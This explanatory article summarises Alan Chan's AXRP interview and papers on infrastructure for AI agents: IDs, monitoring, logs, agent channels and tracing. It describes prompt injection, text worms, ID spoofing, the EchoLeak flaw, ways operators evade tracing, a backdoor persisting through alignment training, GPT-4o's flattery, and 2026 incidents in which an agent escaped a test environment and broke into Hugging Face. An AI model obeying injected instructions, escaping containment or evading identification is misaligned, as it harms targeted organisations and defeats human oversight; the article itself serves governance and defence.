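# Alan Chan on AXRP: IDs, visibility and infrastructure for AI agents

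## What the interview argues and what agent infrastructure is

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as sending email or buying goods, with little supervision. Agent infrastructure means technical systems outside those agents that shape how the agents deal with people, companies and each other. Examples would be an ID that shows a website which agent is visiting, or a way to reverse a payment that an agent made by mistake. Alan Chan, a researcher at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), developed the idea with several coauthors in three papers and explained the reasoning behind it in a short interview in late 2024.

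The interview, *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, is episode 38.1 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Filan talked with Chan for about 24 minutes at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop and released the recording on 16 November 2024. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran the workshop in Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 October, with 160 participants according to its summary, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). At the time of the interview, Chan was about to finish a doctorate at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He had trained in mathematics and machine learning and turned to governance a year and a half or two years earlier. His GovAI profile, *Alan Chan*, now lists him as a senior research fellow with the doctorate complete.

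The earliest paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), dates from January 2024 and is about how governments and the public could learn who uses agents, where, why and how. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) followed in June and describes in outline a way to identify particular running copies of an AI system. The most general paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), was still a draft when Filan and Chan spoke. Chan hoped to release it by December. It came out in January 2025 and later appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

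Chan told Filan that he was very unsure how fast AI would improve, so he looked for measures that people with quite different expectations could accept, preferably ones with a track record in other fields. The harms he had in mind ranged from spam phone calls, which affect older and less educated people most, to cyberattacks and agents working on their own in a biology laboratory.

### Agents and the parties around them

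The papers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues describe it by how much a system works out for itself, how far it pursues goals, how directly it affects the world, and how long-term its goals are. A language model that can plan and book a holiday has more agency than an image classifier, which has little. Much of the difference comes from scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory, planning routines and access to tools.

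An agent's developers include the people who write its scaffolding as well as those who train its model. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users, and may be a different company from the developer. Microsoft, for example, deployed OpenAI's models in its own products. A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as a person, an online shop or another agent. Some users run agents themselves, on their own or rented hardware, so an injured party has no separate deployer to ask for help.

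The papers call one running copy of an agent an "instance". For Chan and colleagues, an instance corresponds to an initial user and a context window, the stretch of text that a model works from. That is roughly one chat session, although asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer starts a new instance. The 2025 paper adds the instance's memory and available tools, and compares an instance to a running program, which has its own process number even when someone has opened the same program twice. Telling instances apart matters because two instances of the same system can behave very differently. One may have a malicious user, and another may have read a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker planted so that the agent would follow the attacker's instructions. If a website could only block the whole system, blocking one hijacked instance would also cut off every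 other user.

### What counts as agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to influence how agents interact with their environments and what effects they have there. The systems may be new or extend old ones. In his interview with Filan, Chan used internet infrastructure as a model, citing HTTPS and public-key cryptography, which let strangers deal with each other securely regardless of their intentions. For agents, he suggested an ID system and a way to trace a worm (a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent) to its source and take it offline.

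The definition excludes three related things. The first is system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself by fine-tuning it, prompting it, filtering its training data or making it unlearn something. The second is the technology that lets an agent run, such as memory systems and cloud computing, although agent infrastructure will often build on it. The third is laws, regulatory action and civic initiatives, which Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to help with. For example, a court can more easily hold someone to a contract if a record shows on whose behalf the agent agreed to it.

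Both the interview and the 2025 paper explain agent infrastructure by comparing it to road infrastructure. Driver training is a system-level intervention because it changes the driver, while roundabouts, traffic lights and speed cameras change the road. Number plates and the registry behind them connect a car to a person. Chan told Filan that societies train drivers carefully but still build roundabouts, because even good drivers make mistakes.

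The definition is unclear in at least one case, the oversight layer, which watches an agent's actions and lets a person or a trusted program step in. The 2025 paper classes this layer as infrastructure, but it also counts scaffolding as part of the agent and notes that some software frameworks for building agents already include an oversight layer. Whether the layer is "external" therefore depends on what one counts as part of the product. Chan ran into the same difficulty in the interview when he discussed restricting an agent's tools, which either the developer or the party on the other side could do.

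### The argument and its weak points

Chan put the case most compactly in a five-minute talk, which *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) places on 23 April 2025. Chan, in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, and the interview together yield an argument with four premises:

1. Agents do harm by acting on their surroundings.
2. Training may fail to make agents behave well.
3. People can change the surroundings so that such failures cost less.
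4. Enough counterparties will take part.

A chatbot's output affects the world through a user, who can ignore it, whereas an agent acts directly. Chan observed in the talk that to scam somebody online, an agent has to contact the victim and obtain bank details or get money transferred, and that it would have no effect if everyone refused to deal with it. Changing an agent's environment is therefore a way to influence what the agent can do.

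However, much harm involves no step that anyone would think to refuse. Chan and colleagues themselves describe an agent that screens CVs, interviews applicants, makes the final choice and then assesses the people it hired. A bias in that agent could take years to show and might be visible only across many companies, while each email and interview looked ordinary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that a population of agents could acquire abilities or aims that no single agent has. The 2025 paper sets aside diffuse effects such as mass unemployment. The premise is therefore sound for scams, theft and spam, but much less useful for harm that accumulates slowly.

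Chan gives two reasons to expect that training will sometimes fail. Developers cannot foresee everything an agent will encounter over a long task, so good behaviour in training may not carry over. Competing companies may also release agents before adding enough safeguards. But companies have commercial reasons to align their products, since few people will pay for an agent that ignores them. Chan acknowledged this incentive in the interview and said that alignment also lets a developer stop customers from using a system to produce spam.

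But that incentive mostly protects the paying user. In a later essay, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan points out that buyers are less likely to choose an agent by its contribution to systemic risks. There is also evidence for the technical worry. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard alignment methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger in the prompt sets off. This premise looks the most secure of the four.

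Infrastructure may fail on the same occasions as training, which would reduce the protection it adds. Chan described it to Filan as one more layer in a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai show how much the protection depends on whether safeguards fail together. Suppose there are ten safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always coincide, the figure is one in ten and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

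Dung and Mai analyse alignment techniques and do not cover infrastructure, but one of the shared weaknesses they list, unwillingness to pay for safety, applies to it too. A company that skimps on training because a rival is about to launch will probably skimp on IDs and logs as well. Chan doubts training both because models can generalise badly and because companies face competitive pressure. Infrastructure helps with the first problem because a bank's limit on payments still holds when a model generalises badly, unless the agent can break into the bank. It helps with competitive pressure mainly where someone other than the AI company, such as the bank, has its own reason to pay.

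Changing the surroundings has many precedents. Banks void fraudulent payments, browsers warn users about sites without HTTPS, and some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks. One response is that such arrangements are already enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites Desai and Riedl (2025) for the view that existing technical and commercial infrastructure does much to constrain troublesome agents, but argues that governing agents by law or by technical means requires identifying them first. Desai and Riedl's view is more convincing for payments, where banks have long had fraud controls, than for dealings between two agents, where Chan and colleagues found no comparable way to establish who is behind the other agent.

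The more serious objection is that infrastructure can itself be attacked. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could capture or corrupt the systems meant to verify them. In one scenario, a single agent registers many identities, which vouch for one another until a reputation system rates the agent as a well-reviewed trading partner. There is already a hint of this on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers found only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Infrastructure can also make people careless. Chan and colleagues note that if users can easily undo an agent's actions, they have less reason to watch it, and developers have less reason to build good oversight. Some harms, such as physical injuries, can't be undone. So the premise holds for some tools and some harms, and each tool has to be justified separately.

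The argument has the least support on participation. In the talk, Chan called enforcement an open question and suggested that websites could turn away agents without a valid ID by using anti-bot software of the kind Cloudflare was trying out. In the later essay, he argued that private companies have strong incentives to build most of what is needed, because users want agents they can control and platforms want useful agents without the spam. He expected weaker incentives for systems that manage systemic risks, and doubted that anti-bot methods would keep working indefinitely.

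The best reply comes from Reid and colleagues, who argue that no authority on the open internet can compel anyone to take part, and that identity controls reach only agents whose operators adopt them. Operators with the most to hide have the least reason to adopt them. Practice so far fits this. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), browser agents often ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may access, and appear designed to get past anti-bot systems. Only one product in the index, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) draws a parallel with email, where standards for verifying senders reduced some kinds of abuse but did not eliminate spam and phishing.

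Agent infrastructure can bring some benefit without universal adoption, but how much depends on the tool. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks (ways to void or undo what an agent did) help the people who install them even if nobody else uses them.

In the talk, Chan called alignment "an important and necessary part of the portfolio" and infrastructure a backup plan. When Filan asked why infrastructure should appeal to a wider range of people than work on the agents themselves, Chan declined to claim that it was more robust. Infrastructure and work on the agents can also reinforce each other. If counterparties avoid agents that lack certain safeguards, developers have a reason to add them.

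### Three kinds of road measure, three functions

During the interview, Filan proposed sorting road safety measures into three kinds, and Chan tried applying the scheme to agents. Some measures make the situation clear to drivers, some physically limit what drivers can do, and some identify drivers so that the authorities can deal with bad ones afterwards. The 2025 paper instead sorts agent infrastructure by function: attribution ties actions and information to particular agents or people, interaction shapes how agents deal with counterparties, and response detects and remedies harmful actions.

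| Filan's kind | On the road | For agents | Nearest function in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the situation clear | Bright lane markings | A reminder of the relevant law, or a warning that a counterparty has bad reviews | No single one; attribution supplies some of the facts |
| Physically limit | Speed bumps | Rate limits; access to a few well-tested functions only | Interaction |
| Identify | Number plates, speed cameras | Agent IDs | Attribution, with some of response |

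Filan's categories match the paper's most closely on identification, although his includes the punishment that follows, which would fall under response in the paper. His scheme has no counterpart to rollbacks, since a car crash can't be reversed. It also has none for commitment devices, such as escrow payments, which let two agents rely on each other's promises. Filan treats clear information as a separate category, while in the paper it is spread across certificates, IDs and messages between agents. Chan remarked that the categories overlap, since an instruction to obey the law could include an instruction to report a shady counterparty.

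Filan's sorting is more useful for asking what still works when an agent behaves badly. Chan said that clear information works on agents that are in some sense law-abiding or that respond to incentives. It does not restrain a malicious agent, though it may stop a well-meaning one from sending its user's money to a scammer. Physical limits work whatever the agent's intentions, as long as it can't find a way around them. Filan compared this to AI control, Redwood Research's work on keeping untrusted models from doing damage. Chan agreed that a good control protocol could become infrastructure if many people adopted it.

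Chan thinks identification also works on bad agents, because other agents can refuse to deal with them. The comparison with roads makes identification look slightly more effective than it is. A counterparty can refuse to deal with an agent only if it can tell that it is one, and an agent without an ID may be harder to spot than a car without number plates because it may look like a person using a browser. Reid and colleagues note that an undeclared agent can use the interface that a company provides for human customers.

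## Agent IDs: what they hold and when they can be trusted

An agent ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string naming one instance of an agent, and attributes, which are any further information about that instance. In the simplest version, which Chan described first to Filan, a person learns that they are dealing with an agent and gets an identifier to quote if they need to tell a company such as OpenAI that the agent caused a problem.

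Everything beyond that is optional. In the June 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three attributes: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also contain certificates or the deployer's name. Some attributes, such as the system card, apply to every instance of a system, while an incident may concern only one.

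The ID refers to an instance because past events are mainly relevant to the instance involved in them. If an agent malfunctioned while dealing with one shop, the next shop it visits in the same session has reason to be careful. Another user's session with the same model has no connection to the incident, unless the two sessions exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account.

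Existing identifiers don't reliably identify a particular agent instance across services. An API token, the credential a program sends when it uses an online service, identifies a user or device to that service only, so it can't connect what an agent did at an airline with what it did at a bank. An IP address can change, and several people can share one. A user account doesn't distinguish between the agents that one customer runs. A watermark marks text or images as AI output and normally carries no information about the instance that produced them, although it could carry an ID.

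Chan also likes IDs because society can make them stricter or looser as evidence comes in. If agents turn out to be mostly harmless, a bare identifier with no user information may be enough. If they keep misbehaving and acquiring new tools, an ID could also point to an accountable user and list the agent's tools, so others can be wary of an agent with too many. But some additions would be hard to reverse. Chan's example was a kill switch tied to IDs, which a government might misuse once AI companies had built it in.

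### Trusting an ID

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can rely on an ID:

1. The ID has arrived as its author created it.
2. The claimed author really did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The counterparty trusts the author.

An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID in transit (tampering), the second by creating an ID in someone else's name (ID spoofing), and the third by attaching a genuine ID to a different instance (instance spoofing). The paper proposes using existing technology against each attack. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, protects messages from tampering. The ID's author can guard against ID spoofing by signing the ID with a private cryptographic key, and a trusted third party can confirm whose key it is. The paper suggests countering instance spoofing with C2PA, a standard that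 cryptographically ties a record of origin to a particular piece of content. An ID tied this way to one instance's messages would not match another instance's messages.

Instance spoofing looks the hardest to stop. A deployer knows which instance produced each message and can sign accordingly, but someone who runs an agent at home holds the key and can sign for as many copies as they like. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research published in April, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that secure hardware that certifies the code it runs makes copying more expensive, but that operators can replicate it across machines. Outsiders are easier to keep out. Under one draft standard, the agent signs each request along with its time and destination, so a thief who copies the credential but not the key can't use it.

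Chan and colleagues set aside the fourth condition and the accuracy of the attributes. Both matter in practice, since a correctly signed ID can link to an outdated system card. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original card.

Even an accurate ID is better evidence of where an agent came from than of whether a counterparty can safely deal with it now. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that reads a prompt injection halfway through a session. Its signature is still valid and it still runs the right model, so it passes every check while following the attacker's instructions.

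### Which instance gets which ID

The proposed format is `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Every instance of a system shares the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. When a user starts a new chat, the deployer generates a new second part. The table applies the paper's rules to harder cases, starting from a chat with the invented identifier `system-a:501`.

| What happens | Resulting ID | Reason |
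|---|---|---|
| The user reopens the saved chat | `system-a:501` | Its history still affects how it behaves |
| The user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | `system-a:502` and `system-a:503`, both linked to 501 | The two versions can now behave independently |
| The user fine-tunes the model | `system-a-tuned:001`, with its system part linked to `system-a` | Further training can change how the system behaves |
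| Software combines 501 with another instance, 640 | `system-a:700`, linked to 501 and 640 | The originals can keep running alongside the composite |

The first two rules conflict if a user opens the same saved chat twice and continues both copies. Both would keep the ID 501 under the rule for reopened chats, but they are separate branches. It seems better to give the second copy a new ID, since otherwise a complaint about one copy would count against the other.

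Users can also avoid the links. Someone who pastes an old conversation into a new chat gets a clean ID for what is in effect the same instance. The deployer could search a user's chats for similar inputs, but Chan and colleagues think this invasive check may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. A user can also combine the outputs of two instances in their own software, creating a composite that the deployer never sees.

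### Tracing a scam call

The paper illustrates the use of IDs with a hypothetical investigation. A user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and directs each to make calls through a telephone service. Each sub-agent gives the service an ID that identifies its deployer and links to the original agent, and the service stores the ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the telephone company alerts the police, who use the IDs to find the deployers and access their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The links lead from the sub-agents to the original agent, whose deployer can identify the user's account.

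The police could also trace the sub-agents' IP addresses through internet providers, if the telephone company had recorded them. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only a modest benefit. IDs would save investigators time, but might not let them do anything they couldn't do before. IDs could save more time on a scam spread over hundreds of sub-agents, because the links would show which calls belonged together.

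The chain can break if a scammer chooses a deployer that doesn't issue IDs or runs the agents privately. The telephone company could then refuse service to agents without IDs, if it could recognise them.

The link between a sub-agent and its parent is also weak when they run at different companies, since the second company may know only what the parent agent passes on. OAuth, the standard for giving an app access to a user's calendar, for example, handles one step of delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no protocol in use that could prove which person had authorised which agent to do what after three or four steps. If the scammer opened the original account under a false name, the sub-agent can be traced only as far as that account.

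### Binding an agent to a person

Identity binding addresses that last problem. Chan and colleagues define it in the 2025 paper as checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations, or a credential could show only that some real person is responsible for the agent. Binding can involve several parties, because an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and their employer may all be partly responsible.

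*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan coauthored, proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, to AI agents. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and states what the agent may do. A travel site could then check that the agent has permission to buy a flight and enforce a spending limit, and the user wouldn't have to put card details in the agent's prompt.

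South and colleagues call this more robustly verifiable than a simple agent ID. It has a clear advantage because a website can enforce a spending limit but not a system card. However, the credential proves only that the user delegated a task, not that the user wanted a particular purchase, which a prompt injection may have caused.

Binding also requires somebody to collect identities, which can leak. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

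### Certificates and the lesson of privacy seals

A certificate contains a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. In one scenario from the ID paper, an auditor checks an agent's history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID before a stranger sends the agent sensitive data. But the auditor would have to see the agent's entire history, and the certificate could not cover anything the agent read afterwards.

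Website privacy seals show how certification can go wrong. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. The study relied on SiteAdvisor, a company that gave websites single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed and tested their downloads for spyware. (Edelman was on its advisory board.) Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's summary of an earlier draft, gives the figures as 5.4% and 2.5%.

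A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal failed this test, so a visitor who knew the figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. Edelman blames weak checks and TRUSTe's income from the companies it certified. TRUSTe relied heavily on companies' own statements and on user complaints, yet concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013, and the case ended in a settlement.

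SiteAdvisor's tests did not exactly match TRUSTe's rules, so a site could follow those rules and still send hundreds of unwanted emails a week. But BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value. This suggests certification can work if the certifier actually checks. Chan and colleagues cite the TRUSTe case and suggest oversight of certifiers. Agents would need more frequent checks than websites, because new instructions or tools can change an agent's behaviour within a session.

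### Theft, self-run agents and tracking

A stolen ID could do more harm than no ID. If an attacker's agent sends spam under someone else's ID, suspicion falls on a person who may not have the money or expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They also say everyone who can see an ID should be able to see whether it has been compromised.

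Lending an ID is harder to prevent. According to the paper, owners would probably hesitate because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation, but if every new chat gets a new ID, each one has little reputation to lose. The deterrent would work better if incidents were linked to the user across instances, but then the ID would become a record of the person.

People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue an ID. If important services required one, these users could be locked out or forced to use a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues HTTPS certificates automatically. That would help with access, but an automatically issued ID might be backed by little more than the owner's claims about how the agent behaves. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict requirements favour organisations with staff to manage credentials, whether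 or not their agents are more trustworthy. People whose legitimate agents are blocked may move to channels that nobody monitors.

The privacy objection applies even to a bare identifier. Websites could record where an ID appears, as they do with cookies, and the times and details of an agent's activities might reveal who its user is. Hackers could steal the deployer's list of which ID belongs to which account, or a government could demand it. Companies might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away.

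Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Services could show each party only the information it needs, and slow down agents without IDs instead of excluding them.

Cryptography can partly help. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the pattern of checks remains visible and could reveal a detailed map of an organisation's agents. Investigators need to link these checks to one another, but doing so compromises privacy, and the survey found no framework that meets both needs. No one has measured the overhead of such checks across very large numbers of agents.

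### Finding the owner of an agent without an ID

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the case to show how hard it is to trace an agent. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met. An ID system might not have helped, because an escaped agent might not present its ID.

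Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to an account without advance registration or the agent's cooperation. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the same content. A match points to a session and the account behind it. The companies run the search themselves, so the authorised body does not see unrelated conversations.

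If the operator isn't trying to hide, an invented reference code in a customer support message is enough to identify the session. But a scammer could have a program rephrase everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. Against hostile operators, the authority instead plants a secret combination of ordinary properties, such as the mood of a message or the layout and purpose of a web page. The AI company then looks for sessions that contain at least a set number of these properties. The operator may know the full list of possible properties but not which ones the authority chose, and removing them all would also remove information the agent needs.

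The table shows results with five planted properties. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the full list and rewrites every listed property it finds.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
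| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in conversations, but when the authority planted nine properties, the method still found 84.7% of marked conversations. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An operator can evade the method completely by discarding every input that contains enough of the listed properties, but in one conversation setting this also discarded 84% of ordinary messages.

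Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 100,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 of them. Stricter settings reduce the number but miss more of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the results as candidates for review, and they would be a poor basis for suspending accounts automatically. The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones used for comparison.

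The method can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware. It works only if the authority can get the agent to read the planted content and the AI company has kept logs of what its models read. Even then, it identifies an account, which may not reveal a person's real name.

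## Monitoring, logs and separate channels for agents

A bank or website can use an agent ID to identify the agent it is dealing with, but the ID reveals little about what that agent has done elsewhere. Tracing a scam back through IDs works only if the deployers kept records. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues therefore treat IDs as one of three measures, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs.

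"Visibility into AI Agents" defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. This differs from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A regulator could know how many agents trade shares for private customers without being able to explain why an agent made a particular trade.

Testing before release can't supply this information, because users later fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or add scaffolding. The paper counts an agent as deployed once it is in use, even if only inside the company that built it. Internal use mattered in 2026, when models under security testing broke into the systems of real organisations.

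### Monitoring and logs

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block an action, pause the agent or alert someone. It doesn't have to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app whose filter deletes abusive messages on arrival, whether or not the app keeps a chat history. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models on similar terms, with live checks for abuse and no logs. (Google's "no-logging" option kept them for 72 hours.)

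A monitor has to decide at once, so it works best for rules whose violations are easy to recognise, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It can also hold a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do. Some problems show up only across many agents. For example, sellers' agents that raise prices together may be colluding. A monitor could look for correlated price changes and use IDs to see which agents had dealt with each other.

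An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs and outputs. It lets investigators look for problems that nobody thought to check for at the time. Slow harms, such as a hiring agent's bias, may show up only in years of records, so the logs have to outlast the agent. Investigators may also have to combine several logs, because a user can replace one agent with another to continue the same work. But a log kept for years threatens the user's privacy far more than a filter that stores nothing, so Chan and colleagues suggest recording only summaries or samples where the risk is low.

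Automated checks miss many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across many companies.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it can't see |
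|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Everything its agents read and write | What happens to other people and agents afterwards |
| Tool or service provider | Requests to its own service | The user's instructions, and the agent's actions elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | How much computing power a customer uses | Whether the customer is running agents, unless it investigates |
| Regulator | What others report or hand over | Anything that nobody has reported |

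When people run agents themselves, no deployer keeps a log of what the agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could ask their largest customers for proof of monitoring. But a few providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records would show why an agent did harm. Its approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to the organisation's practices. The paper sorts the causes of incidents into three groups.

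| Cause | Meaning | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Problems in how the developer built or configured the agent | An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Change logs, training documentation, system prompt, logs of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | Problems in the task or surroundings | A support agent can't load a customer's order history and gives generic advice | User's prompt, web pages and other material the agent read, tool settings and errors |
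| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans to duplicate it | The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions |

Flaws in the system and the surroundings lead to the agent's errors, so the groups form a chain. "Cognitive" describes the agent's observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The agent's written reasoning helps with all three groups, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

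EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal private information. The public notices don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised that they weren't and obeyed anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning, along with the change logs for Microsoft's fix, to tell which happened.

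Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report contain a redacted log and the exact version of the system, while the company keeps the full log for investigators. Whether investigators can get the full log depends on how long the company keeps it. Anthropic, at the time, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. It had agreements with some approved business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that such agreements may make a thorough investigation impossible, and they suggest strict rules about who qualifies.

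### Separate channels and the text worm

An agent channel keeps agent traffic apart from other traffic to the same service, so that the service can restrict agents without cutting off people. Chan told Filan that the easiest version is a separate API (an interface for software). Airbnb, for example, could have one for agents alongside its regular API. A more drastic version would give agents their own IP addresses, or even their own servers and network hardware. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues also describe a makeshift version that needs no new interface. A website could treat any visitor that clicks faster than a human as a likely agent and offer it fewer functions.

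Chan argues that a separate channel for agents would help if a text worm spread from one AI assistant to the next. Suppose guests' and hosts' assistants exchange messages through a booking site's agent API, and a worm starts to spread there. The site can close the API to stop the worm from spreading by that route, and people can still book rooms on the ordinary website. This is milder than a kill switch because the agents themselves keep running.

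That also means the infected assistants stay infected. They can send the worm by email, through another company's service or through the web pages meant for people. How much this matters depends on the share of infections that pass through the channel. If each infected assistant infects *R* others on average, and a share *c* of those infections uses the channel, closing it leaves

R × (1 − c)

new infections per assistant. The worm dies out only if this number is below one. With *R* = 3, a channel that carries half the infections isn't enough, since 1.5 remain and the worm keeps growing. The channel would have to carry more than two-thirds.

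A separate channel is useful in an emergency only if most agents already use it. Chan and colleagues would attract them with simpler pages, faster responses and higher request limits, while keeping tight limits on the human website. Filan pointed out that agent developers might welcome the separation because they wouldn't want humans cluttering up their channel. The channel is most attractive while agents struggle with websites designed for people. The 2025 paper warned that they might not struggle for long, and that it could be important to get them onto separate channels early.

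A website can also tell agents what it allows. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, present a file format for this, `agent-permissions.json`. It extends the idea of robots.txt from what automated visitors may fetch to what they may do on a page. The site's owner puts the file at a standard address and can link individual pages to different rules. It can contain:

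- rules for particular buttons and links, such as allowing an agent to click "Post" at most ten times an hour, or only after a person confirms
- guidelines in ordinary language, such as adding "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates
- the addresses of APIs that the site would rather have agents use

The last item would help move agents into a separate channel. The format needs no login system and costs a small website almost nothing. It suits shops and booking services better than sites that depend on advertising, which need human visitors.

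Nothing forces an agent to obey the file. Marro and colleagues argue that the big search engines have mostly respected robots.txt voluntarily for decades, and that websites could concentrate on blocking the agents that break the rules. But search engines had reasons to stay on good terms with websites, and data-scraping companies and browser agents often ignore robots.txt. The file's guidelines in ordinary language can also look just like a prompt injection to an agent, because they are text on a website telling it what to do. Developers would have to teach agents to follow the file without trusting everything else on the site.

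### Reporting incidents and undoing actions

A deployer can't see what its agent's messages do to someone else's agent, so Chan and colleagues propose that counterparties, including other agents, report incidents. For agents that people run on their own computers, these reports may be the only source of information about incidents. Companies might hide incidents to protect their reputations, which is why aviation has confidential reporting. Agents could flood such a system with convincing false reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which established safety fields study routinely.

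Rollbacks could help against the worm, since a messaging service could delete unread copies. Chan and colleagues also mention undoing data theft, but the victim can only limit the damage, for instance by changing exposed passwords.

Easy rollbacks encourage users to be careless because someone else bears the cost, which is a form of moral hazard. A shop will struggle to predict demand if its customers can cancel whatever their agents ordered. The paper proposes treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying a premium or a share of each loss. This would give them a reason to watch their agents, and perhaps to choose more reliable ones.

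### The 2026 testing incidents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that after a break-in in July 2026, the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and determine that an autonomous agent was at work. It could not tell from the log which model the agent used or who was running it. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands, so the company used an openly available model on its own machines. It also reported the break-in to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the disclosure.

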